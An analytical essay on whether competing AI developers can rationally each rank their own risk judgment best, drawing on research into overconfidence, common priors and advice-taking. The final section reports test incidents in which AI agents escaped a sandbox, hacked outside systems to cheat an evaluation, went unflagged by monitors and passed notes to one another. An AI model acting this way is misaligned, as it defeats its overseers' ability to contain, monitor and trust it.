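Of these explanations, only good news about oneself works for developers that update correctly on their evidence and share a prior (they would have the same beliefs if they had the same evidence). How confident could all five developers be under these conditions?

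Leaving ties aside, exactly one of the five developers is the best-informed. If the probability each developer gives to being that one is right on average, the five probabilities must sum to 1 when averaged over all the evidence the developers might have received. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) state the general rule that, in a rational population, the average probability people give to being in the top fraction y must equal y. With five developers and one top place, the average must be 20%.

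If five developers each put their own chance of being the best at 60%, their probabilities sum to 3. This can happen occasionally, because all five may have had good news at the same time. But it can happen at most one time in three. If it happened more often, the sum would average more than 1 even if it were zero in every other case, and the average can't exceed 1 when only one developer can be the best.

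All five developers can be confident at the same time in at most one case in six. Developers that say 60% should be right 60% of the time, but when all five are confident, only one is right. Each such case must therefore be balanced by at least five in which only one developer is confident and it is right. Those six cases contain ten confident claims, of which six are correct.

The five thermometer owners are an extreme example. Each was rightly about 90% sure of owning the best one, so their probabilities summed to about 4.5. But if one thermometer in 20 gets a certificate like theirs, five owners picked at random would all have one only about once in three million draws. Someone who kept meeting such groups should start to doubt the certificates.

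Benoît and colleagues give another rule for when people say only that they are probably near the top. If a fraction x of a group believe they each have at least a probability q of being in the top fraction y, and y is smaller than q, then q times x cannot exceed y if they are all rational. On average, then, no more than two of the five developers can rationally think they are more likely than not to be the best. The rule also suggests that Svenson's drivers may not have been rational after all. About 82% of the Americans put themselves in the top 30% for skill. If they meant that they had at least an even chance of being there, rational updating allows at most 60% to say so. However, Svenson didn't ask how sure they were, and some may have meant something else.

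If all five developers were confident about a single question, an outsider could attribute it to luck. Luck is a poor explanation if they are all confident about many separate questions, each with its own evidence, or if they know about one another's confidence. *Are Disagreements Honest?*, a review of research on disagreement, reports that honest truth-seekers who share a prior should not knowingly disagree. A developer that learns an equally rational rival also ranks itself first should infer that the rival has favorable evidence too, and lower its opinion of itself. If the rival still ranks itself first after learning of this, the developer should take that into account as well. Developers that share a prior can't keep updating this way indefinitely and all still rank themselves first.

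So if every developer stays confident, and they all mean what they say, either they have different priors or at least some of them are making a mistake. Such mistakes can last a long time. In *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) studied managers who competed against one another repeatedly for large rewards and learned how they had ranked each time. The managers still overestimated how well they would do. They also remembered their past results as better than they had been, and those who made one error tended to make the other.

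### Confidence that sound reasoning cannot explain

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2015) used the rules about adding up to test whether people are more confident than sound reasoning allows. They ran two experiments at Carnegie Mellon University, both with easy quizzes, the kind on which people are most likely to rank themselves too high.

In the first experiment, 129 participants gave complete answers. Before taking a 20-question quiz of maths and logic puzzles, they saw sample questions, and half of them also saw how other people had scored. They then chose whether to try to win $10 by scoring well enough compared with earlier test-takers or by drawing a blue chip from a bag.

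When half the chips were blue, 74% of the participants preferred to win by scoring in the top half. This shows only that they thought they had at least a 50% chance, which nearly everyone in a group can rationally think, so it doesn't establish overplacement. Many of them weren't very sure, and about a fifth switched to the bag when the experimenters raised the share of blue chips to 60%. Altogether, 64% of the participants still preferred to rely on their scores at that share, below the limit of 83% for a rational group. In a harder choice between scoring in the top 30% and drawing from a bag with half its chips blue, 52% relied on their scores, against a limit of 60%. Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2008) concluded in *A Proper Test of Overconfidence*, an early version of the paper, that these results gave them no evidence of real overconfidence.

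They reached a different conclusion when they compared the participants' choices with their scores. The people who bet on reaching the top 30% thought they had at least an even chance, so if they were right, at least half of them should have got there. Only 33% did, about what a random group would achieve. A rational group would do this badly less than 1% of the time. Among the people who chose to bet on reaching the top half rather than enter a draw with a 60% chance of winning, at least 60% should have reached it. About 55% did, and bad luck could explain that gap.

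In the second experiment, 74 students took five practice questions and then stated their chance of scoring in the top half on a similar quiz. To encourage honesty, the experimenters later had a computer pick a random percentage. If the student had stated a higher number, she won $10 by scoring in the top half. If not, she won $10 with the probability the computer had picked. A student who believes she has a 70% chance does best by saying so. If she says 90% and the computer picks 80%, she is left with her own 70% chance of winning instead of an 80% one.

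On average, the students gave themselves a 67.2% chance of finishing in the top half. The correct average was 50%, or nearly 52% after adjusting for the requirement that they choose even numbers. Of those who gave themselves at least an 80% chance, 58% finished in the top half. Students who had answered all five practice questions correctly gave themselves a 71% chance on average, and 71% of them succeeded. Those who had answered three or four correctly were nearly as confident, but only about 40% of them succeeded. Most of the excess confidence came from this group.

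Benoît and colleagues caution that some participants may have bet on themselves because they enjoyed it or wanted to look capable. Doing so cost them little; in the second experiment, a student who overstated her chances by 30 percentage points lost less than 54 cents on average. The payment rule is also hard to understand, and some students may have thought that a higher number would improve their odds. In the published paper, they therefore conclude only that the results don't fit a population of rational people who care only about money.

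The comparisons with actual scores have a subtler problem. If participants wrongly expected the quiz to measure logical ability well, even people with good reason to think they were logical would have scored lower than they expected. Their mistake would have been about the quiz rather than their own ability. Showing participants sample questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Benoît and colleagues also list four other experiments that tested for overplacement properly. Two found it and two, including Moore and Healy's, did not. Benoît and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear how common or large the effect is. Real overplacement probably exists on easy tasks, but neither of their own two experiments tested anything as hard as judging catastrophic risk. Their participants also had help that developers lack, such as sample questions and, in many cases, a chart of other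 people's scores.

### Whether different priors excuse the belief

A developer that ranks itself first could reply that it has made no mistake and just started from a different prior. If one company's leaders have always thought that careful testing reveals most dangers, and another's that it reveals few, both could be reasoning correctly from their priors.

Hanson (2006) argues in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* that this excuse usually fails. He asks people to consider where their priors came from. Suppose you are more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited a gene for optimism. Siblings inherit genes at random, so having the gene is no evidence about whether things will turn out well. Hanson thinks it might be irrational to stay more optimistic than she is.

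To make the argument precise, Hanson imagines what a person would have believed before learning which prior they were going to have. He calls this belief a pre-prior. A person is pre-rational if their prior matches what they would get by updating the pre-prior on the news of who received which prior. In symbols, if qᵢ is person i's pre-prior, p₁ to pₙ are the priors that everyone received, and E is any event, the condition is

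qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

For example, suppose Anna and Ben run rival developers. Anna's prior gives a 10% chance that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, and Ben's gives 40%. Anna accepts that they could easily have had each other's priors if they had grown up in each other's families. By Hanson's condition, she must put the chance of danger at 10% given their actual priors, but at 40% if the priors were swapped. Yet swapping their childhoods would not make AI systems any more dangerous, so the two probabilities must be equal, and Anna and Ben must therefore have the same prior.

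Anna can keep her 10% only if she believes that her outlook would have been different had the danger been different, and that Ben's would not have been, except to the extent that his outlook varies with hers. Hanson makes the same argument about two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can blame the disagreement on ordinary inherited differences, because inheritance works the same way for both of them and has nothing to do with the size of the universe.

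A developer that appeals to its prior is assuming that whatever shaped its outlook is a better guide to the danger than whatever shaped its rivals' outlooks. This is close to assuming that it is the best-informed, which is the belief that the prior was supposed to justify.

*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, an essay on Hanson's paper, finds his argument for the condition interesting but "not clearly right". One difficulty is that nobody holds a pre-prior. People learn about genes and upbringing long after they have acquired their basic outlook, so it isn't obvious why a belief they never held should constrain their current beliefs. Hanson replies that the condition still holds if one builds this later knowledge into both the prior and the pre-prior, but that doesn't explain why a rational person has to meet the condition. Few scholars seem to have taken up the question. In *Rationality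 Requires Common Priors*, a blog post he wrote twelve years after the paper came out, Hanson counted only 17 citations of it.

A broader objection is that every belief depends on habits of thought that people didn't choose, including the belief that a particular upbringing makes someone unreliable. If people had to give up every outlook whose origin they couldn't independently justify, they would have nothing left to reason with. On this view, Anna may learn that her childhood made her optimistic and still be entitled to some of her optimism, especially if she has arguments for it that Ben can't answer.

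The objection is a good defence of having a prior, but it doesn't give Anna a reason to trust hers more than Ben's, since he needs one too. If she can point to evidence that people with her background have made more accurate forecasts, Ben can examine it and change his mind. Otherwise, her beliefs may be consistent, but she has no grounds for thinking her estimate of the danger is more precise than his.

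## Why the quality of one's own judgment is hard to see from inside

Anna could still look for grounds by examining her own thinking. She knows which arguments she weighed and where she felt unsure, while Ben sees only her conclusion. But psychologists have found several reasons why people learn less about the quality of their judgment this way than they expect.

### Spotting a mistake takes the skill to avoid it

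Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and miss the error when rereading. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that many intellectual skills work this way, so people who lack a skill are also poorly equipped to notice that they lack it. They tested Cornell students on logic, on grammar and on how well their ratings of jokes matched those of professional comedians, and asked them to guess their rank. Across four studies, students in the bottom quarter scored on average in the 12th percentile, meaning they had beaten about 12% of the others, but estimated that they were in the 62nd.

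Weak students were also worse at judging other people's work. After the grammar test, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top each graded five classmates' tests. The correlation between their grades and the actual scores averaged 0.37 for the bottom group and 0.66 for the top group. The top students then raised their estimates of their own rank, because they had discovered that others did worse than they had assumed. The bottom students did not lower theirs, although the tests they graded were on average much better than their own. A developer that ranks itself against its rivals needs the same ability to recognise good work by others.

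In the last study, 140 students tried ten logic problems. The bottom quarter solved an average of 0.3 problems and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students then had a short lesson in this kind of reasoning. Among the bottom quarter, those who had the lesson lowered their average estimate from 5.3 to 1.0, while those who did an unrelated task raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

Much of Kruger and Dunning's main result has a more ordinary explanation. Suppose nobody knows how they rank, and everyone guesses the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, who average about the 12th, will overestimate themselves by more than 50 points. The top quarter, who average about the 87th, will underestimate themselves by about 22. This looks a lot like what Kruger and Dunning found, even though skilled and unskilled people in the example know equally little about their own rank.

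Kruger and Dunning had considered regression to the mean, the tendency of imperfect estimates to fall closer to the middle than the scores they track. They argued that regression alone would produce equally large errors at both ends, whereas their weakest students were much further off than their strongest. But people also tend to rank themselves above average, which enlarges the error at the bottom and shrinks it at the top, as Krueger and Mueller argued in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They found that the errors were no longer lopsided once they removed the effect of either regression or this general upward shift.

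The usual method exaggerates the pattern further because it uses one test score both to sort people by ability and to measure how wrong they are about themselves. A student who has an unlucky day lands in the bottom group and also appears to have overestimated their ability. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* calls this reuse of the score "double dipping".

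*Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by using separate sets of puzzles. Its 151 participants first solved 48 shape-pattern puzzles, which measured their skill. They then solved 90 more, rating their confidence after each answer, and at the end estimated their score and rank. Less skilled people still overestimated their rank more (correlation −0.57), but they were appropriately less confident in their individual answers than skilled people. They were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information to go on. They used what they had as efficiently as anyone else. In the paper's statistical model, differences in performance produced the whole pattern, and differences in self-insight slightly weakened it.

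A later study, *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, also found that people who knew less were not overconfident, but that their confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right.

Half of the students had a logic lesson after they had all taken the test, and regression can't explain why only that half lowered their estimates of how they had done. This result shows that new knowledge can expose old mistakes, but not that ignorance makes people more confident than experts. Students who solved almost none of the problems thought they had solved more than half, so they weren't knowingly guessing and presumably had a method that seemed sensible. McIntosh and colleagues' weaker participants, by contrast, could often tell that they were stuck. A developer with a plausible but faulty way of estimating risk may be more like the logic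 students.

This research suggests that all five developers have only a vague idea of their rank and tend to guess too high. It gives no reason to think that the least precise one is the most boastful. *The future of metacognition research* distinguishes confidence in a particular answer from people's view of their overall ability. A developer could have a good sense of which of its test results to trust and still be badly wrong about how its judgment compares with a rival's.

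### Forecasts that no outcome corrects

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained. Over 100 such forecasts, it should rain about 30 times. If it rains 50 times, the forecaster has clear evidence of a mistake and can adjust.

A developer estimating the chance that a release causes a catastrophe gets no such correction. As with the twelve uneventful releases described earlier, a clean record is likely even if the estimate is several times too low, so the first outcome that could reveal the mistake would be a catastrophe.

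As long as nothing goes wrong, the developer that gave the lowest probability of harm will have the best forecasting record, whatever the true risk is. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. After a release that causes no harm, a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. A developer that judged itself by this record would learn only that its forecast was optimistic, not whether it was accurate.

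People can get plenty of feedback and still not learn how good their judgment is. Kruger and Dunning wondered why years of schooling had not taught their students that they were weak at grammar or logic. One reason they give is that people seldom criticise one another to their faces. Another is that failure is ambiguous. Success usually takes skill, effort and a bit of luck, and people can fail for lack of any one of these, so those who fail can blame something other than their skill.

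AI developers can interpret the same near miss differently. If a model gets out of a test environment and staff catch it within an hour, one team may conclude that its monitoring works and another that its containment doesn't. Developers can also check many of their smaller forecasts, such as how often a safeguard will fail in testing. A good record on those is evidence of good judgment, but catastrophes may depend on conditions that the tests leave out.

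### One's own reasons and other people's conclusions

People also have much more information about their own thinking than about anyone else's. *You don't know me, but I know you* (Pronin, Kruger and colleagues, 2001) reported six studies of what it called the illusion of asymmetric insight. People thought they knew their peers better than their peers knew them. They considered their own private thoughts and feelings especially revealing of who they were, but thought observable behaviour revealed more about other people than about themselves. College roommates also believed they knew themselves better than their peers knew themselves.

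A developer is in much the same position. Its leaders have sat through the internal arguments about a release, and they know which objections they answered and which tests they repeated. But they may see nothing of a rival's process beyond the release and a published safety report. If they assume that report fairly represents the rival's thinking, the rival will look careless.

Suppose a rival is equally likely to be thorough or careless, and that 80% of thorough developers and 90% of careless ones publish only a short report. A short report should lower the chance that the rival is thorough only slightly, from 50% to about 47%. A reader who forgets how much thorough developers leave out might lower it much further. The rival can make the same mistake about the reader.

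*Explaining the Illusion of Asymmetric Insight* (2019) accepts that the illusion exists but disputes the usual explanations, and attributes it partly to people's tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence in a biased way. By this explanation, fuller reports might not remove the illusion if they were still open to interpretation.

The same difference in access affects how people look for bias. When Ben wants to know whether Anna is biased, he looks at her conclusions and her interests. When Anna asks the same question about herself, she looks inward, finds no sense of being biased, and may take this as evidence that she isn't. Pronin, Lin and Ross, in *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), asked 24 Stanford students how strongly they showed eight well-documented biases, such as taking credit for success but not blame for failure. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students rated themselves at 5.31 and the average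 American at 6.75. Stanford students might be right to think they reason better than most Americans, so the researchers asked another 30 to compare themselves with their classmates. These students rated themselves at 5.05 and their classmates at 5.85, a smaller gap in the same direction.

The second group did, however, rate themselves slightly worse than their classmates for procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long work will take, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. People find out about these failings when a deadline passes or their hands shake. Similarly, 76 travellers surveyed at San Francisco airport thought they were less prone than others to biases that people rarely notice in themselves, but equally prone to the noticeable ones. The hard-to-notice biases were mostly also more embarrassing, so vanity may explain part of the difference.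 Misjudging catastrophic risk is both hard to notice and embarrassing.

Telling people about a bias did little to help them see it in themselves. Pronin and colleagues asked 91 students to rate themselves on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than the average student overall. The students then read that 70–80% of people do this, and said how an accurate, objective measure would rate them. Of the 79, 24% thought it would rate them less favourably than they had rated themselves, 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some who stood by their ratings were probably right, since up to half the group could be above its median, but 60 of the 91 students either stood by their above-average ratings or thought them too modest.

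In a final experiment, 20 pairs of students took a bogus test of social intelligence. The experimenter told one randomly chosen member of each pair that they had done well and the other that they had done badly. In 15 pairs, the successful student thought the test was more valid than the unsuccessful one did. Students in these pairs then rated, from 1 to 7, how much each person's score had influenced that person's opinion of the test. On average, they gave their partners 4.30 and themselves 3.57. The gap came almost entirely from the successful students, who gave their partners 5.00 and themselves 3.67. The unsuccessful students gave 3.60 and 3.40. The experiment was small, but it suggests that a leading developer might attribute a warning from one that has fallen behind to envy, without asking whether its own success had made it complacent.

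### Moving too little towards other people's estimates

A developer that can't judge itself well could still improve its estimate by taking account of others' estimates. People do this, but not enough. In a typical experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer, which shows how much weight they gave the advice. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) measured these weights in three studies, and in a fourth measured what people would pay for advice. Participants gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also formed views of their advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

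One's own opinion may deserve more weight than advice, but *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter on this research, notes that people give advice less than the ideal weight in studies where experimenters can calculate it, such as Yaniv and Kleinberger's. *Seeking advice* describes the underweighting of advice as the most consistent finding in the field, and adds that people only sometimes combine their estimates with advice, although averaging usually works best.

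A developer loses fairly little accuracy by discounting a single adviser. If two developers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, each does best to move halfway to the other's estimate, which raises its precision (the inverse of the variance) from 1 to 2. Moving only 30% of the way still raises it to about 1.7.

Underweighting other people's opinions loses much more precision when there are several advisers, because people don't give a larger group more weight. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that participants gave other people's opinions about the same combined weight whether there were two, four or eight of them. A developer with four equally good rivals should give their judgments 80% of the weight, which gives a precision of 5. If it gives them only 30%, the precision is about 1.95.

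If the optimist in the opening case knew its rivals' estimates, it would hold back even after discounting them heavily, and would go ahead only if it nearly ignored them.

Developers may give little weight to outside views that differ widely from their own. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving other people's advice*, found that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own first estimate. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes two of his experiments, in which participants estimated the dates of historical events and saw advice that was near their estimate, at an intermediate distance or far away. They gave the far advice the least weight. This can be reasonable if far-off advice probably comes from someone careless, but it also leads people to discount the advice that could correct them most.

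One explanation for this discounting is that, as Yaniv and colleagues put it, people are privy to their own thoughts but not to other people's. Anna can recall the reasons for her estimate, but she knows only the number Ben gave.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the same thesis, defends some of this caution. Participants would earn more in the laboratory if they took more advice, but outside it, trusting too readily can hurt them. A developer might have similar reasons to distrust rivals who would gain from its hesitation. This gives it a reason to ignore public warnings that it thinks are insincere, but a weaker reason to ignore a rival's restraint, because a rival that holds back gives up a chance to get ahead.

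### Whether expertise helps

Developers employ some of the world's leading AI researchers, but research on doctors gives only limited reason to expect such experts to know the limits of their own judgment better than students do. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, a review of research on doctors' self-assessment, reports that Kruger and Dunning's pattern appears in medicine too, with poor performers overestimating themselves and strong ones, if anything, underrating themselves. The statistical objections apply here as well, so the pattern doesn't establish that the worst doctors have the least insight. But it does suggest that many doctors misjudge their own performance despite their training.

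Knowledge can also make people less open to correction. In Yaniv's studies, more knowledgeable participants discounted advice more. They were right to do so if they knew more than their advisers, but a developer that merely believes it knows more will probably discount advice too.

The closest evidence on AI researchers comes from *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. The survey asked for the probability that each paper would be accepted, and mentioned that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the past four years. The median answer was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of submissions.

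This result is harder to excuse than Svenson's finding about drivers. Authors with favorable evidence about their own papers could each reasonably give a high probability, but the average prediction should still have been close to the actual acceptance rate. About 27% of the responses concerned papers that the conference later accepted, while the average prediction was 67.7%. Unexpectedly strict reviewing doesn't explain the gap, because the conference's acceptance rate was higher than the one given in the question.

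The authors' predictions matched the actual acceptance rate quite well up to about 35%. Higher predictions had no relationship to the acceptance rate, so authors who gave their papers a 90% chance did no better than those who said 50%.

More senior authors did slightly better. Rastogi and colleagues compared authors whom the conference had invited to review papers with those it had invited to be meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewing and help decide which papers get in. The meta-reviewers had an average Brier score of 0.33 and the reviewers 0.36 (lower is better), a difference that could have been due to chance. Authors who were in neither group did worse. But anyone who answers 50% for every paper is certain to score 0.25, so even the meta-reviewers would have done better on average by giving that answer every time.

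Only about 27% of the possible responses came in, and accurate predictions earned no reward. Some authors may also have exaggerated in case their answers leaked to reviewers, despite assurances that they wouldn't. Two committees that independently judged the same papers disagreed on 23% of them, which made acceptance hard to predict. But an author who understood this would have made a prediction closer to the usual acceptance rate.

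Feedback did not reliably lower authors' opinions of their papers either. Rastogi and colleagues asked authors who had seen the first reviews whether their view of each paper's contribution had changed. For papers the conference later rejected, that view had become more positive in more than 30% of responses.

Authors knew more about how their own papers compare with each other. When the conference accepted only one of two papers an author had ranked, it accepted the higher-ranked one 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Conference organisers can use these rankings even if authors are far too optimistic about acceptance. The Isotonic Mechanism changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. If an author ranks paper A above paper B, but reviewers give A a 4 and B a 6, both papers get a 5.

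Su, Zhang and colleagues tested this method in *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024), using authors' rankings from another leading conference, which received 6,538 submissions. The rankings contained useful information about the papers' quality. In a *Rejoinder* (2026) to comments on the experiment, Su and colleagues welcomed proposals to combine the method with other signals.

These results fit together if authors can judge fairly well which of their own papers is better but are poor at judging how either compares with other people's. Similarly, a developer's staff might correctly see that this year's risk assessment is more careful than last year's, or that one team's forecasts are more reliable than another's. To conclude that their company is the best-informed of the five, they would need to compare its work with outsiders' work, which is the kind of comparison the NeurIPS authors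 got wrong.

### Agreement inside one company

Discussion among a developer's staff could remove some of their individual errors. Rastogi and colleagues found that when two co-authors each ranked the same pair of their joint NeurIPS papers, they disagreed 32% of the time, about as often as authors disagreed with the conference's decisions. The survey had asked authors not to compare answers, so it recorded these differences before discussion could reduce them.

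A company gains more from pooling its staff's views when the staff make different mistakes. Suppose ten employees each estimate a risk with an error of standard deviation 1. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten estimates has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 10. If half of the variance comes from something the employees share, such as the same tests or training, the precision is only about 1.8. The company should then give its own view about 65% of the weight when combining it with the estimate of an independent outsider whose precision is 1, but it would give it 91% if it overlooked the shared part.

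Hiring can make this worse. Suppose a step's true value is −1, people's estimates are spread around that value with a standard deviation of 1, and a company attracts only people whose estimates are −0.5 or higher. Its staff will on average put the value at about +0.14, so they will favour taking a harmful step. Their estimates will also vary only about half as much as other people's, which will look like a consensus. Hiring more such employees would make the company more confident in its estimate without making the estimate more accurate.

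People seem bad at spotting this problem. In Cognition and Culture's *Decision-making for a social world*, an online discussion, Yaniv describes experiments in which participants trusted agreement between related sources too much, which made them comfortable and overconfident. They also trusted independent opinions too little when those opinions conflicted. If developers do the same, they will be reassured by their own staff's agreement and learn too little from their rivals' disagreement, even when the rivals' views contain more new information.

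Groups also share the illusion of asymmetric insight. In Pronin, Kruger and colleagues' sixth study, group members believed their group understood rival groups better than those groups understood it. Colleagues who discuss a rival may therefore confirm one another's low opinion of its judgment, since none of them has heard the rival's own discussions. They are more likely to correct one another if some of them have worked for the rival, or if they each write down their estimates before the meeting.

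## What AI developers have said about their judgment, and how it held up

The studies of students, drivers and conference authors give reason to expect developers to overrate their judgment, but none of them was of a developer. More direct evidence comes from what founders and executives have said about their companies, and from cases where someone checked a company's assessment of itself.

### Reasons for starting another company

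A founder might claim that a new company will judge the danger of AI better than existing ones, that it will have better values, or only that someone responsible needs to be at the frontier. OpenAI's founders mostly argued from values. In a May 2015 email that later became evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Altman didn't suggest that he or Musk understood the danger better than Google's researchers. When the founders announced OpenAI that December, they said the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

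In another email from the lawsuit, sent in 2017, OpenAI co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that they shared his fear of an AI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. They objected that the terms Musk wanted could give him the same kind of control.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI added the argument that it must work at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with the right values that came close to building human-level AI first. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and a company that underrates its rivals might never judge that one did.

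Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. When the company raised its first $124 million that May, it said it aimed to develop AI systems that people could better understand and control, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. Amodei's complaint about OpenAI concerned its leaders' character. The website Frontier Voices reports that he doubted whether OpenAI had "a real and serious conviction" about safety. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, he gave distrust and dishonesty as his reasons for leaving. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, summarises the company's founding thesis as the claims that a company with this purpose has to be at the frontier and that competing on safety would lead its rivals to improve theirs.

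Two later companies came closer to claiming superior judgment. When Musk founded xAI in 2023, he argued that an AI built to understand the universe would find people interesting and so would not wipe them out. If he was right, he had noticed something about the danger that his rivals had missed. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to advance AI as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. The founders mainly argued that their business model would protect them from commercial pressure. But to keep safety ahead, they would have to be able to tell how far it had advanced, so they were also relying on their own judgment.

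The argument about the frontier alone can't justify starting a new company. In the model of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that someone takes a harmful step rises from about 50% with four developers to 58% with five, if the fifth is no better than the rest. The founders of a fifth company must therefore believe that it will bring some other benefit or improve the other four. Amodei's "race to the top" is a claim that a new company can improve the others. To bring the overall chance back down to 50%, all five developers would have to cut their individual chance of taking the harmful step from about 16% to 13%. This could happen, but the newcomer can lead its rivals toward safer practices only if it knows which practices are safer.

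### What executives claimed

In 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of thinking that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic told Fortune (2025) that Amodei had never claimed that "only Anthropic" could build safe and powerful AI, and pointed out that he had called for transparency rules that would also apply to Anthropic. Amodei could still think that Anthropic judges the risk best, even if he considers other companies competent.

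Later statements come closer to ranking the developers. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, interpreted the prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic was best placed to deal with AI risk. The words it quoted were milder, and described a "different approach from that of a typical company".

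A month later, Amodei criticized his rivals more directly. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he accused other AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a copy of the Axios article, he said that these executives repeat slogans about human control without taking the hard questions behind them seriously. If they hadn't thought about those questions, their estimates would deserve less weight. But Amodei was judging them by their public slogans and products while he knew his own company's reasoning from the inside, which is the mismatch behind the illusion of asymmetric insight.

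Amodei gave his longest defence of Anthropic's record on 21 October, in an X post replying to Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things that he thought were hard to reconcile with the company's stated concerns, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer.

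*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces much of Amodei's reply to Calvin. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that this works far better if the company is at the frontier. He said he had learned this "repeatedly". He was proud of the company's record and thought its costly decisions far outweighed Calvin's list, but he agreed that some of Calvin's examples were mistakes.

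Most of the nine decisions show that the developers were careful. For example, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and competitors advertise their own more permissive models. Amodei explained that letting very few dangerous requests through means blocking many harmless ones, even after months of work on the filters. Like the careful developer described earlier, Anthropic is strict because it can't yet tell dangerous requests from harmless ones well enough. That may be the right decision, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's estimates are better than anyone else's.

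Amodei made one claim about evidence in the reply. He said that Anthropic had seen worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to misuse the models for weapons. Its rivals may have seen similar things, though, and he didn't compare Anthropic's evidence with theirs.

In September, Altman was confident in the whole industry, so he wasn't ranking himself above his rivals. He might be overestimating everyone's ability to proceed safely. He and other executives also said that companies have incentives to limit advances in AI, according to The Irish Times. The Straits Times' *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* reports that Altman and Huang thought companies would pace the technology safely without regulation.

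That is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI had said days earlier. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements because it was concerned that AI could speed up its own development and because some of its agents had gone rogue. Altman may have meant that rules would be useful but not essential, or he may have expressed more confidence on a conference stage than his company had in its policy proposals.

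### When someone checked

Anthropic and OpenAI have both been wrong about the safety of their own tests. In July 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude models had hacked three companies during tests that lacked the monitoring it uses on public versions. The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI had deliberately left safeguards off for that test, that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and that the agents had been passing notes to one another for months.

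Turning safeguards off can be reasonable when a developer wants to measure the most a model can do. The mistake was to assume that the test environment would confine a model running without safeguards. Both companies had expert staff and more data on their own models than any outsider, but repeating a test doesn't correct a mistake that is present in every run.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told Gioino and other reporters after the incidents that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not represent how people use the model. He also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If he is right, developers may struggle to work out what went wrong even after an incident.

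According to Calvin's list, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the hacking was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence that the models had bad goals, and later walked the letter back. In thezvi's summary of his reply, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled three items on the list better: the letter, the draft bill, and the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". The incidents were ambiguous, and Anthropic initially chose the explanation that reflected better on its models. However, the company did correct itself, and a single case can't establish a habit.

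Developers have also misjudged the tests they use to measure AI ability. In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a test of how well AI systems write software. People can find mistakes in a coding test because they can check whether a program works.

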